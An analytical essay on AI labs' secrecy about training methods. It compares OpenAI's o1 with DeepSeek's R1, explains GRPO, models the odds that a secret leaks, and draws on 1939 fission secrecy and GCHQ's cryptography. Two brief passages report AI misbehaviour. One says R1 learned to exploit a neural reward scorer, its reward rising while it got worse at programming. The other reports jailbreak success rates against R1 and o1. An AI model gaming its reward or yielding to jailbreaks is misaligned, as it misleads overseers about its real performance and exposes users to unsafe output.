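The largest gap, 17 points on SimpleQA, probably has little to do with reasoning. The test measures how many facts a model has stored, and GPT-4o already led DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, by 13 points. If o1 was built on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI assumes, most of the gap existed before either company began reasoning training.

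The science result is harder to interpret, because DeepSeek matched o1 but not with the model it meant people to use. R1 scored below even o1-preview, which had scored 73.3% in September. R1-Zero, a companion model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored 75.8%, level with o1. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages. R1 went through several further stages of training to fix this, but it did worse on science.

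R1 also came close to o1 on newer problems, solving an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems in the 2025 AIME, while o1 solved 12. In late January 2025, the two models shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one.

WeirdML, a less familiar test in which models write code to solve 19 unusual machine-learning problems, shows a longer lag. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses its results to compare open-weight and closed models. R1 was the first strong open reasoning model on this test, but it did not catch up with OpenAI's. DeepSeek's improved R1 of May 2025 and the Chinese models that followed it also fell short of o1. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had reached o1's level. This is one benchmark, and the post treats its conclusions as tentative.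 Still, a developer choosing its own tests could report parity after four months when another test showed none after eleven.

R1 also lacked o1's safeguards. In DeepSeek's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), R1 gave unsafe answers 86% of the time, compared with 12% for o1. A separate filter cut R1's rate to 4%, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

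### Why it took only four months

One reason is that the last stage, training a model once the method is known, was short. Earlier sections allowed three months for it. Guo and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips and that the further training for R1 took about 80 hours. Together that is less than 12 days, excluding failed experiments and the pretraining of the underlying model. Nearly all of the four months was therefore available for working out the method and preparing to use it.

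DeepSeek may not have needed all of that time to work out the method, since part of it was probably spent waiting for V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek released V3 only in December 2024, and the November preview used a different, smaller base model, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

DeepSeek could also have been working on reasoning before September. Ten weeks is very little time to go from nothing to a public preview, especially with several failed approaches along the way, and DeepSeek already had its algorithm. But no dated experiment proves it had a head start. Guo and colleagues describe a trial on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024, which they chose because it came out before o1 and so could not have learned from a reasoning model's outputs. The trial itself is undated, and at least some of its testing came after OpenAI announced o1, because the results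 include the 2025 AIME, which had not yet taken place at the time of the announcement.

The timing of the releases suggests that the announcement also redirected effort. No rival released a reasoning model in the ten months before o1-preview, and five developers released their first in the six months after it. If each of the five had been equally likely to do so at any time between November 2023 and February 2025, the chance of all five falling after the announcement would have been about 0.35⁵, or 1 in 200. This calculation doesn't account for the improvement in base models everywhere and the accumulation of relevant papers, which might have bunched the releases together in late 2024 even without o1. But the releases would probably not have started so soon after the announcement by coincidence.

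Copying is the weakest of the proposed explanations for how quickly rivals worked out reasoning models. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on its models' outputs, but customers could not see o1's raw chains of thought, which would have been the most useful part. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3's training text included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models. They say that this was unintentional and that the text ended in July 2024, which would exclude anything written by o1. Their trial on Qwen2-Math-7B also shows that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without such material. The trained model scored 22% on AIME, against 8% for Alibaba's own finished version, though this was still far below R1's 80%. All of this evidence comes from DeepSeek, which has an interest in showing that it did not copy.

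The most plausible explanation is that rivals already had the component techniques and several ideas about how to combine them, and OpenAI then showed that one of those ideas worked. That gave rivals good reason to put more people and chips on it, and to keep going when their first attempts failed.

### What each period of secrecy bought

Suppose that OpenAI had a result it could have announced at the start, and hid it for *h* months. Rivals need *r* months to match it after an announcement that leaves out the method, or *I* months from the start if nobody announces anything. They get there by whichever route is quicker, so

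delay from hiding the result = min(I, h + r) − min(I, r)

With *h* = 10 and *r* = 4, rivals would have caught up in month 4 if OpenAI had announced the result immediately. In fact, no rival had released a reasoning model by month 10, so *I* was probably more than 10, and hiding the result delayed rivals by 6 to 10 months.

That range depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that rivals would have reacted as quickly in late 2023 as they did to o1, but their base models were weaker then and they might have been slower. If they had needed eight months, the delay could have been as short as two months. The second is that OpenAI had something worth announcing before April 2024. If it didn't, *h* falls to 5 and the delay to between 1 and 5 months. The lower figures in these ranges also require that some rival was about to succeed without OpenAI's help, and there is no direct evidence of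 that.

Hiding the method must have delayed R1 by less than four months, because DeepSeek would have needed some of that time even with full instructions. DeepSeek's November preview gives a tighter limit. If DeepSeek could have prepared the problems, run the training and tested the model in a month, which is an invented but reasonable figure, secrecy about the method delayed that preview by about six weeks. If the rumour about Anthropic is true, secrecy would have delayed it by two weeks at most.

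The gap on WeirdML lasted longer, but ignorance of the basic method is unlikely to explain it after January 2025, when DeepSeek published a working version. OpenAI may have had further unpublished techniques, or more compute. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took about ten times as much compute to train as R1, though it calls its figure for o1 speculative.

OpenAI probably gained more by hiding o1's raw chains of thought than by hiding the algorithm, at least against smaller developers. Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter base model in two ways. Reinforcement learning gave it an AIME score of 47%, while training on examples generated by R1, most of them worked solutions, gave it 73% with far less compute. A small developer with access to o1's reasoning could have used the second method in September 2024. DeepSeek's preview displayed its reasoning from November, but the 50-message limit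 made it a poor source of training examples. In January DeepSeek released R1's weights under a licence that, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes, lets others train new models on R1's outputs, so a developer could generate as many examples as its compute allowed.

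## DeepSeek-R1: one laboratory publishes what the others withhold

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, it also published a paper on how it trained the model. OpenAI had withheld its own method, but other developers could now read about one that worked. A method stays secret only as long as every developer that has it withholds it. How long that lasts depends on how many developers are willing to publish, how far behind the leaders they are, and how much they leave out.

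### What DeepSeek published

The January preprint described the method. A peer-reviewed version followed in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the *Nature* version gave the training cost for the first time, and that the referees' comments led DeepSeek to say more about its data and the model's safety.

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the pretrained model underneath its ordinary chatbot. It first trained R1-Zero from it by reinforcement learning alone, which raised the score on the AIME mathematics exam from 15.6% to 77.9%. It then built R1 in four further stages. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for each, including AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests:

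| Stage | What DeepSeek did | AIME | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1, stage 1 | Trained V3-Base on thousands of tidied-up solutions from R1-Zero | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1, stage 3 | Trained V3-Base on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning | 78.1% | 62.1% |
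| R1, stage 4 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability. The later stages mainly produced a model that people would want to use, and the first of them temporarily made it much worse at mathematics.

For reasoning problems, DeepSeek used rewards that a simple program can calculate, by comparing a mathematics answer with the correct one or running code through a set of tests. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether they are correct. It avoided using a neural network to score the reasoning because its early trials had shown that the model could learn to exploit the scorer.

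DeepSeek did use such networks in stage 4, to judge helpfulness and safety, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. In an experiment with the helpfulness scorer, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. Another developer who didn't know this could waste a lot of compute finding it out.

The training took 147,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 an hour. That figure excludes the earlier, smaller-scale experiments and the cost of V3-Base, which was about $6 million according to Scientific American. But V3 was also an open model, so another developer could start from it without paying the $6 million.

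### How GRPO works

All the reinforcement learning uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek had already published in 2024. GRPO determines how strongly each of the model's answers should count as an example to follow or avoid.

Suppose the model answers one problem four times and only the first answer is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are:

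Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here *rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*, and *Aᵢ* is its "advantage". The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Second, third and fourth | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 each |

Training then adjusts the weights so that the first answer becomes more likely and the other three less likely. (The exact numbers depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. If the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by three instead of four, the advantages become 1.5 and −0.5.)

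Two brakes keep the model from changing too fast. For each answer, GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × drift

where ρ is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The "clip" function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so a good answer earns nothing extra once its probability has risen by more than a factor of 1 + ε. The last term penalises drift away from an earlier copy of the model, and DeepSeek replaced that copy every 400 steps. It set ε to 10 for R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which allows an eleven-fold rise. According to the paper, a lower value can cut off the learning signal from many of the model's words, while a higher one can make training unstable. Nobody could have read that setting off R1's answers.

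An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an answer is. GRPO saves memory and compute by omitting that network. The supplement to the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) compares the two on mathematics problems. PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO therefore made the training easier and reduced the resources it needed, but it probably wasn't indispensable.

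If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The problems must therefore be neither too easy nor too hard. If a model solves a problem with probability *q*, a group of *G* answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G

DeepSeek used groups of 16. A problem that the model solves one time in five gives a useful group 97% of the time, but a problem that it solves one time in a hundred does so only 15% of the time. Choosing the problems is thus a large part of the method, and DeepSeek said much less about how it chose them.

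### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek described the problems it used for training by type and number: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, plus bug-fixing tasks and general requests. It did not release the problems themselves with the paper. In the revised preprint, DeepSeek promises to release the data "to the public at xxx", with no address filled in.

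The published numbers also don't quite match. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, or 332,800 problems. DeepSeek says this is 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 problems, more than twice the number of reasoning problems listed. R1-Zero may have learned from a different set, but readers can't check this.

Even less is public about V3-Base. DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages and e-books. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying it obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers. The releases listed in the paper include weights and the software for running the models, but not the software for training them.

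Surveys can also misreport published details. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later extended to cover R1, describes stage 3 as continuing from the stage 2 model. DeepSeek's appendix says that stage 3 started again from V3-Base, so a developer who relied on the survey would have trained a different model.

### What others did with the method

Researchers started trying the method on other models in 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* cites follow-up work by three groups. Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing AI models, set up Open-R1 to rebuild the parts that DeepSeek hadn't released. Pan and colleagues tried R1-Zero's approach on small models in a project called TinyZero, and Liu and colleagues also built on that approach.

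By September 2025, eight months after the release, enough of this work existed to help settle the dispute over whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the *Nature* referees, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure it hadn't, but that other laboratories' replication attempts suggested the method probably worked well enough without such outputs. Hugging Face was running one of those attempts, so he was well informed but not a detached observer. Huan Sun of Ohio State University said that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

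This is good evidence that the central idea spread quickly, but weaker evidence that other developers could rebuild R1. Getting a small model to improve at number puzzles or school mathematics takes far less compute, data and engineering than training one with 671 billion parameters.

Outsiders also improved the algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. A correct answer has an advantage of 3.9 if it is the only correct one of 16, but only 1 if half are correct. A 2025 proposal called Dr. GRPO drops the division, although the model then learns less from rare successes on hard problems. *OR Else* notes that Dr. GRPO also corrects a bias that can reward longer answers. Both DeepSeek and OpenAI could use these improvements.

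### The weakest link

OpenAI couldn't prevent this spread by withholding its own method. The method DeepSeek published may differ from OpenAI's, but a developer that wants a reasoning model doesn't care whose method it uses. If DeepSeek had withheld its method too, developers might still have learned how to train a reasoning model, because Moonshot AI released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 the same month and described its training.

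The general argument is that a group keeps a secret only as well as its least secretive member, a problem that physicists ran into with nuclear fission in 1939. If *n* laboratories have the method and each has a chance *p* of publishing it within a year, independently of the others, then

chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of publishing a method, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Lowering each laboratory's chance to 5% only reduces the combined chance to 40%. Each laboratory's chance would have to fall to about 1% to bring the combined chance down to 10%.

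Ten laboratories at 10% keep the method secret for about 11 months on average, and ten at 5% keep it secret for about 23 months. That gain depends on all ten being more cautious at once. If only one laboratory halves its chance from 10%, the method stays secret for less than one additional month.

### Are the decisions independent?

The formula treats each laboratory's decision as independent, which is unrealistic because laboratories face the same laws and investors and watch the same rivals. Suppose that half of all years are "open" years, in which each laboratory has a 19% chance of publishing, and half are "closed" years, in which each has a 1% chance. The average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one publishes falls from 65% to 49%. Shared pressure helps to keep secrets because publications cluster in the open years, when one would be enough to reveal the method.

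Laboratories also differ in how likely they are to publish. If one has a 55% chance of publishing and the other nine have 5% each, the average is again 10%, but the chance that at least one publishes rises to 72%. If the nine then stopped publishing, that chance would still be 55%. This is closer to the situation in January 2025, when DeepSeek published habitually and most of its strongest rivals did not.

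| Ten laboratories, average chance 10% | Chance that at least one publishes in a year |
|---|---|
| All decide together | 10% |
| Open and closed years | 49% |
| Independent and equal | 65% |
| One frequent publisher, nine cautious laboratories | 72% |
| Never more than one publishes in the same year | 100% |

The last row is the upper limit. The outcome could come close to it if a laboratory published mainly to stand out and lost interest once another had published.

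The evidence from after R1 suggests that openness can also be contagious. Epoch AI reports that several Chinese developers released open-weight models after R1, and that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and named DeepSeek as a reason. Such imitation can't change how soon the first laboratory gives a particular method away, because it only starts afterwards. It makes the next secret harder to keep. (Baidu's decision was about weights, though, and a company can release those while saying little about its method.)

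### Chinchilla: a secret that three laboratories shared

In 2022, DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which showed that developers had been making their language models too large and training them on too little text. With the same compute, a smaller model trained on more text would perform better. The finding was valuable and, unlike the method for R1, simple enough to pass on in conversation.

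If Buck and Anders are right that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this, at least three laboratories had the result and two stayed silent. Once DeepMind published its paper, their silence no longer kept the result from anyone. The case also shows that a laboratory that publishes isn't necessarily behind the leaders. It can't be used to estimate how many months OpenAI and Anthropic gained by staying silent, because nobody has said publicly when they made the discovery.

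Buck and Anders know of relatively little that was common knowledge at the leading companies but not public. This fits the argument, since a secret has more chances to leak when more laboratories share it. But it may only mean that the companies seldom learn each other's secrets. Outsiders also would not have heard of a secret that all the companies had kept well.

### How much a publisher gives away

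The clock in the formula starts only when a laboratory that might publish has the method. If the most open laboratories are also behind the leaders, then

time the method stays secret = time until a publisher has it + time until it publishes

DeepSeek published its method with the model's release, which made the second term almost zero, but the first term still gave OpenAI a four-month lead after its announcement. If OpenAI's method dates from its "Q*" project in November 2023, it was 14 months old by the time DeepSeek described a similar one. A leader can use those months to develop newer methods, so a developer in DeepSeek's position may publish a method that the leader has already moved beyond.

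Buck and Anders think that open-weight developers have probably relied heavily on distillation. If so, the methods these developers publish may be further behind than the four to eight months that their models' scores suggest.

A training method that is no longer new to the leading developer can still be very useful to those further behind. R1's method was a few months behind OpenAI's but well ahead of what most university groups and small companies had. Publishing such a method can therefore close much of the gap between these groups and developers like DeepSeek without threatening the leader.

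Withholding details delays competitors less than it seems to. Buck and Anders don't consider the hidden data mixes very important, but they are judging what outsiders need for safety research, and a competitor would probably miss the data more. Developers who wanted to reproduce R1's training had to find their own problems, but mathematics and programming contests supply thousands with known answers. They would have needed a large team to assemble a dataset like V3-Base's 14.8 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek had released the model's weights, so they didn't have to.

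### Who still publishes in 2026

No developer near the frontier publishes a full training recipe, if that includes the training data. The leading American companies withhold most of their methods, and even open-weight developers often hide their data mixes. Complete recipes come from developers further from the frontier, such as the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit organisation that releases data and code along with the weights of its Olmo models. Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text, but those are small models.

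A few developers much closer to the leaders meet a looser standard, which requires open weights and a substantial account of the training. They include DeepSeek, which published a technical report with V4 Pro, and Moonshot AI, which released the weights of Kimi K3.

Other companies have become less dependable sources of open models. Meta gave researchers the logbook of OPT-175B and published a paper on Llama 3.1, and in July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in favour of open models. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta reportedly had discussed not releasing its largest Llama 4 model openly and was planning a closed successor, though it also intended to offer open versions "eventually". Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba, whose Qwen models many researchers have used to test R1's method, was also becoming less open.

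Losing one or two publishers makes little difference while several remain. Suppose, as an invented example, that Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each had an independent 50% chance of publishing an important method within a year of finding it. The chance that at least one of them published it would be 94%. That would fall to 88% without Meta, 75% without Alibaba as well, and 50% if a third laboratory stopped publishing. If all four stopped, the method would stay secret until someone stole it, took it to a new job or rediscovered it. In this example, the decisions of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI now matter more than those of Meta and Alibaba did. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also have commercial reasons to stop publishing.

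## Nuclear fission and public-key cryptography: two older attempts at secrecy

In early 1939, a few physicists tried to keep research that might lead to an atomic bomb out of the journals. The attempt collapsed within weeks because a laboratory in Paris would not join. American physicists tried again in 1940, with more success. In the 1970s, mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret. American academics found the same ideas two to six years later, without any product or announcement to show that it could be done.

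### Szilard's proposal

When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split and release energy. This process, called fission, was public knowledge by January 1939. Nobody yet knew whether a splitting nucleus also releases new neutrons, which could split further nuclei. If each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction *f* of them cause another fission, a chain reaction grows when

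ν × f > 1

For a chain reaction to grow, more than half of the neutrons must cause another fission if each fission releases two, but 29% is enough if each releases 3.5. The number of neutrons per fission, ν, therefore affected how feasible a reactor or bomb looked.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In *Scientists with a secret*, a history that draws on the participants' papers and interviews, Weart describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

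In January 1939 Szilard asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and Szilard took to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, that a cable might follow if the New York physicists agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission research but not secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

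The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They had already sent their papers to the *Physical Review* when Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the journal to hold them. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Authors would submit papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a laboratory in Washington agreed to cooperate.

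Joliot refused in early April. On 22 April his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, well above the Columbia group's estimate of about two and the true value of about 2.5. According to Weart, this paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted one British and three German physicists to alert their governments, and both countries then started official research programmes.

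### Why the French refused

Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his group expected nuclear power to arrive long before nuclear weapons. They needed recognition to raise money for research on nuclear power. They also thought privately circulated papers would reach Germany anyway. A mistaken news report had led them to believe the Washington laboratory had already published their main result.

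They also doubted everyone would keep to the agreement. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind it. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or another leading physicist might have made the agreement more plausible.

A simple model shows why this doubt mattered. Suppose that a group values successful joint secrecy at *S* and would lose *V* if someone else published first. If the chance of that is *q*, staying silent is worthwhile only when

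(1 − q) × S > q × V, or q < S / (S + V)

If recognition matters four times as much to the group as secrecy, it should stay silent only if *q*, the chance that another group publishes, is below 20%. The French believed that scientists everywhere were working on the question, but only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. Suppose each other group has an independent 5% chance of publishing. With ten other groups, the weakest-link formula gives a *q* of 40%, so the French should publish. With one, *q* is 5%, and they should stay silent. The numbers are invented, but overestimating the competition can lead a group to give up a secret it could have kept.

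Weart writes that the plan came "within an inch of success". It might have delayed the government programmes, but it probably could not have hidden the prospect of nuclear energy for long. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), an article on the public reaction to the discovery, it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer. Between June 1939 and February 1940, physicists in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union worked out, without publishing it, that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many. They all started from the published neutron results, so this shows how quickly separate groups can take the next step, not how quickly they would have found those results themselves.

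### The censorship of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Americans mostly continued until June 1940, when Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his position on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. The committee would circulate sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and eventually publish them with their original dates, so the authors would still get credit.

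Within weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. It helped that nearly every important American physics paper went through the *Physical Review*, and that France was falling to German troops. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

The system came slightly too late for one important result. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton had sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element suitable for fission, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to withhold it. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published an experiment by two Berkeley scientists who had observed the first step of this process. They had not noticed its connection with fission, so they had no reason to withhold the result.

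The measurement that may have mattered most was of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. In spring 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that it absorbs very few, which made graphite, a form of carbon, a good moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but withheld it when George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, also asked. Later that year, German physicists measured the absorption themselves and wrongly concluded that it was too high. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it.

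If the secrecy caused this, withholding one number delayed the German reactor programme for more than four years, until the end of the war. Weart claims only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the war's course, and a German reactor would have been only one step towards a bomb. To use the American figure, German physicists would have had to trust it over their own and obtain very pure graphite, since impurities absorb neutrons. The historian Mark Walker argues that German army officials learned that purer carbon could work but preferred heavy water because of the cost. If so, publishing the American figure would have made little difference.

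Still, the carbon measurement shows how a secret can last when a rival tries to rediscover it, gets a wrong answer and stops looking. DeepSeek's early experiments with reasoning models also failed, but by the time it released R1, OpenAI had shown that such models could work. German physicists had no such evidence that a graphite reactor could work, because the Americans also kept their first one secret.

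### What silence gave away

Censorship can reveal that there is something to hide. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet bomb project, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. In 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work, the authorities recalled him from the front.

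Such a gap is easy to notice in a busy field. If journals normally carry an average of λ papers a month on a subject, and the papers appear independently, the chance of seeing none for *t* months is

e^(−λt)

At two papers a month, four empty months would happen by chance about once in 3,000 times. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but secrecy is not the only other one, because wartime physicists might have stopped publishing when they moved to radar or other military work. Flerov could judge the silence better than most people because he had worked on fission himself.

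His letter probably brought the Soviet project forward by less than the story suggests. The Soviet scientist V.A. Maslov had already called for military research on uranium in his *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), which cited mostly foreign papers. Soviet intelligence also had better sources than the absence of published articles. *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*, a post on the personal research blog Coldspur, says that the British official John Cairncross began supplying Moscow with secret documents in 1941.

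When a rival stops publishing on a subject, outsiders may suspect that it has found something, but they do not learn the method. An AI laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing on one technique would draw attention to it, but outsiders would have less to go on if the laboratory published almost nothing in the whole field. GCHQ's mathematicians had never published on public-key cryptography, so outsiders could not notice a stop in publication.

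### GCHQ's discoveries

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, and almost everyone assumed this was unavoidable. Banks and governments sent keys by courier, which was expensive and risky.

James Ellis of GCHQ began to doubt that secure communication required a shared key after reading an American report from 1944 on secure telephones. In the system it described, the person receiving a call would add noise to the line and then subtract it, but an eavesdropper could not subtract it. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, an internal account from 1987, Ellis recalls then working out in bed one night that written messages could also be secure without a shared key.

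He imagined three enormous look-up tables, M₁, M₂ and M₃. The recipient picks a random number *k*, looks it up in M₁ and sends the result to the other person. That person combines it with the message *p* using M₂ and sends back the encrypted text. The recipient decrypts this using M₃ and *k*:

M₃[M₂[p, M₁[k]], k] = p

An eavesdropper may have all three tables but can't work backwards to *k*. No real machine could hold tables that large. Ellis had proved that the idea was mathematically possible, but he had not found a practical method. He circulated the proof inside GCHQ in January 1970, and nobody there found such a method for almost four years.

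Clifford Cocks found a workable method of public-key encryption in November 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says a colleague described the problem to him one afternoon and he laid the groundwork for a solution overnight. He thinks it helped that he didn't realise how many people had already failed.

In his scheme, which he set out in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973), the recipient chooses two large prime numbers *P* and *Q* and announces only their product *N*. The sender turns a message *C*, written as a number, into

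D = Cᴺ mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by *N*. With *P* = 5 and *Q* = 7, *N* is 35, and the message 12 becomes 3. The recipient uses the two primes to turn 3 back into 12. Anyone can factorise 35, but factorising the product of two very large primes takes an impractical amount of work.

Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different method in January 1974 and a simpler one that autumn. In the simpler version, two people agree publicly on a number *x*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends *x*ᵃ, and the other picks *b* and sends *x*ᵇ. (They use arithmetic with remainders, which makes it hard to recover *a* or *b*.) Each raises the number received to the power of their own secret number, so both get the same key:

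(xᵇ)ᵃ = (xᵃ)ᵇ

### How long outsiders took

Whitfield Diffie had been travelling around the United States looking for people to help him develop his ideas on cryptography. Nextgov's *How the Encryption Revolution Almost Didn't Happen* (2014) dates his first meeting with Martin Hellman, at Stanford, to September 1974. Diffie and Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography, then a working method identical to Williamson's simpler one. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed with RSA, of which Cocks's scheme is a special case.

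| Idea | Found at GCHQ | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key is possible | January 1970 | January 1976 | 6 years |
| Encryption using the product of two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Autumn 1974 | November 1976 | About 2 years |

The public dates come from Cocks's talk *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (2008). Williamson's gap is the least certain because he did not write up his method until August 1976, in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*. He explains there that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he could not prove it secure. The gap is only three months if measured from that paper.

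As far as anyone has shown, the academics rediscovered these ideas independently. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to parallel invention. The academics needed no rare equipment, so secrecy accounted for nearly all of the gap in knowledge.

The delay in using the ideas may have been much shorter. GCHQ considered building the system but found it too expensive. Williamson estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. Commercial products arrived only around 1985, eight years after RSA. Publication in 1973 would hardly have helped manufacturers if they were waiting for cheaper chips, but it could have brought their products forward by more than three years if they needed those eight years for development.

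Once the general idea was public and more people could work on it, outsiders found a working method in 10 months and RSA in 15. GCHQ had needed 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's scheme. But publishing an idea doesn't always lead to a quick solution. In 1984 Shamir proposed encryption in which a person's name or address serves as the public key. Cocks found his efficient method in 1998, and he and two American researchers published separate solutions in 2001.

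GCHQ also misjudged how close its rivals were. In July 1976 Ellis wrote that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their proposal work. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the US National Security Agency's history centre, they had a method a month later. By October an official at the agency had concluded that the secret was out. If Buck's account of o1 is right, OpenAI made the opposite mistake and thought its rivals knew more than they did. Neither organisation could tell how much time it had left.

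Secrecy also kept useful ideas away from GCHQ. Its staff worried about how to check who had sent a message, and Ellis found a solution in Diffie and Hellman's first paper. Schneier says in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that digital signatures never occurred to the British.

GCHQ did not reveal its discoveries until 1997. Singh reports in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* that it nearly did so in 1987 but became more cautious after a retired intelligence officer published embarrassing memoirs. The last two decades of secrecy denied GCHQ's mathematicians credit but delayed nobody else's work. There may be other secret cryptographic discoveries that outsiders still haven't made. The table can't include these, so its gaps may be shorter than average.

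### Which conditions apply to AI

| | Fission | Public-key cryptography | Leading AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups close to the result | Two in early 1939, then more | One agency and the allies it told | Several companies |
| Public evidence that it was possible | Fission, and soon the neutrons | None before 1976 | Every release |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, later through journal editors | Official secrecy | Contracts and internal security |
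| Scarce materials | Uranium, heavy water, pure graphite | None for discovery | Chips |

AI laboratories most resemble the physicists of 1939 in the number of groups and the rewards for being first. They also work in rival countries, and no authority can bind them all. Breit's solution relied on journal editors, so it would be hard to repeat with AI developers, who can publish on their own websites.

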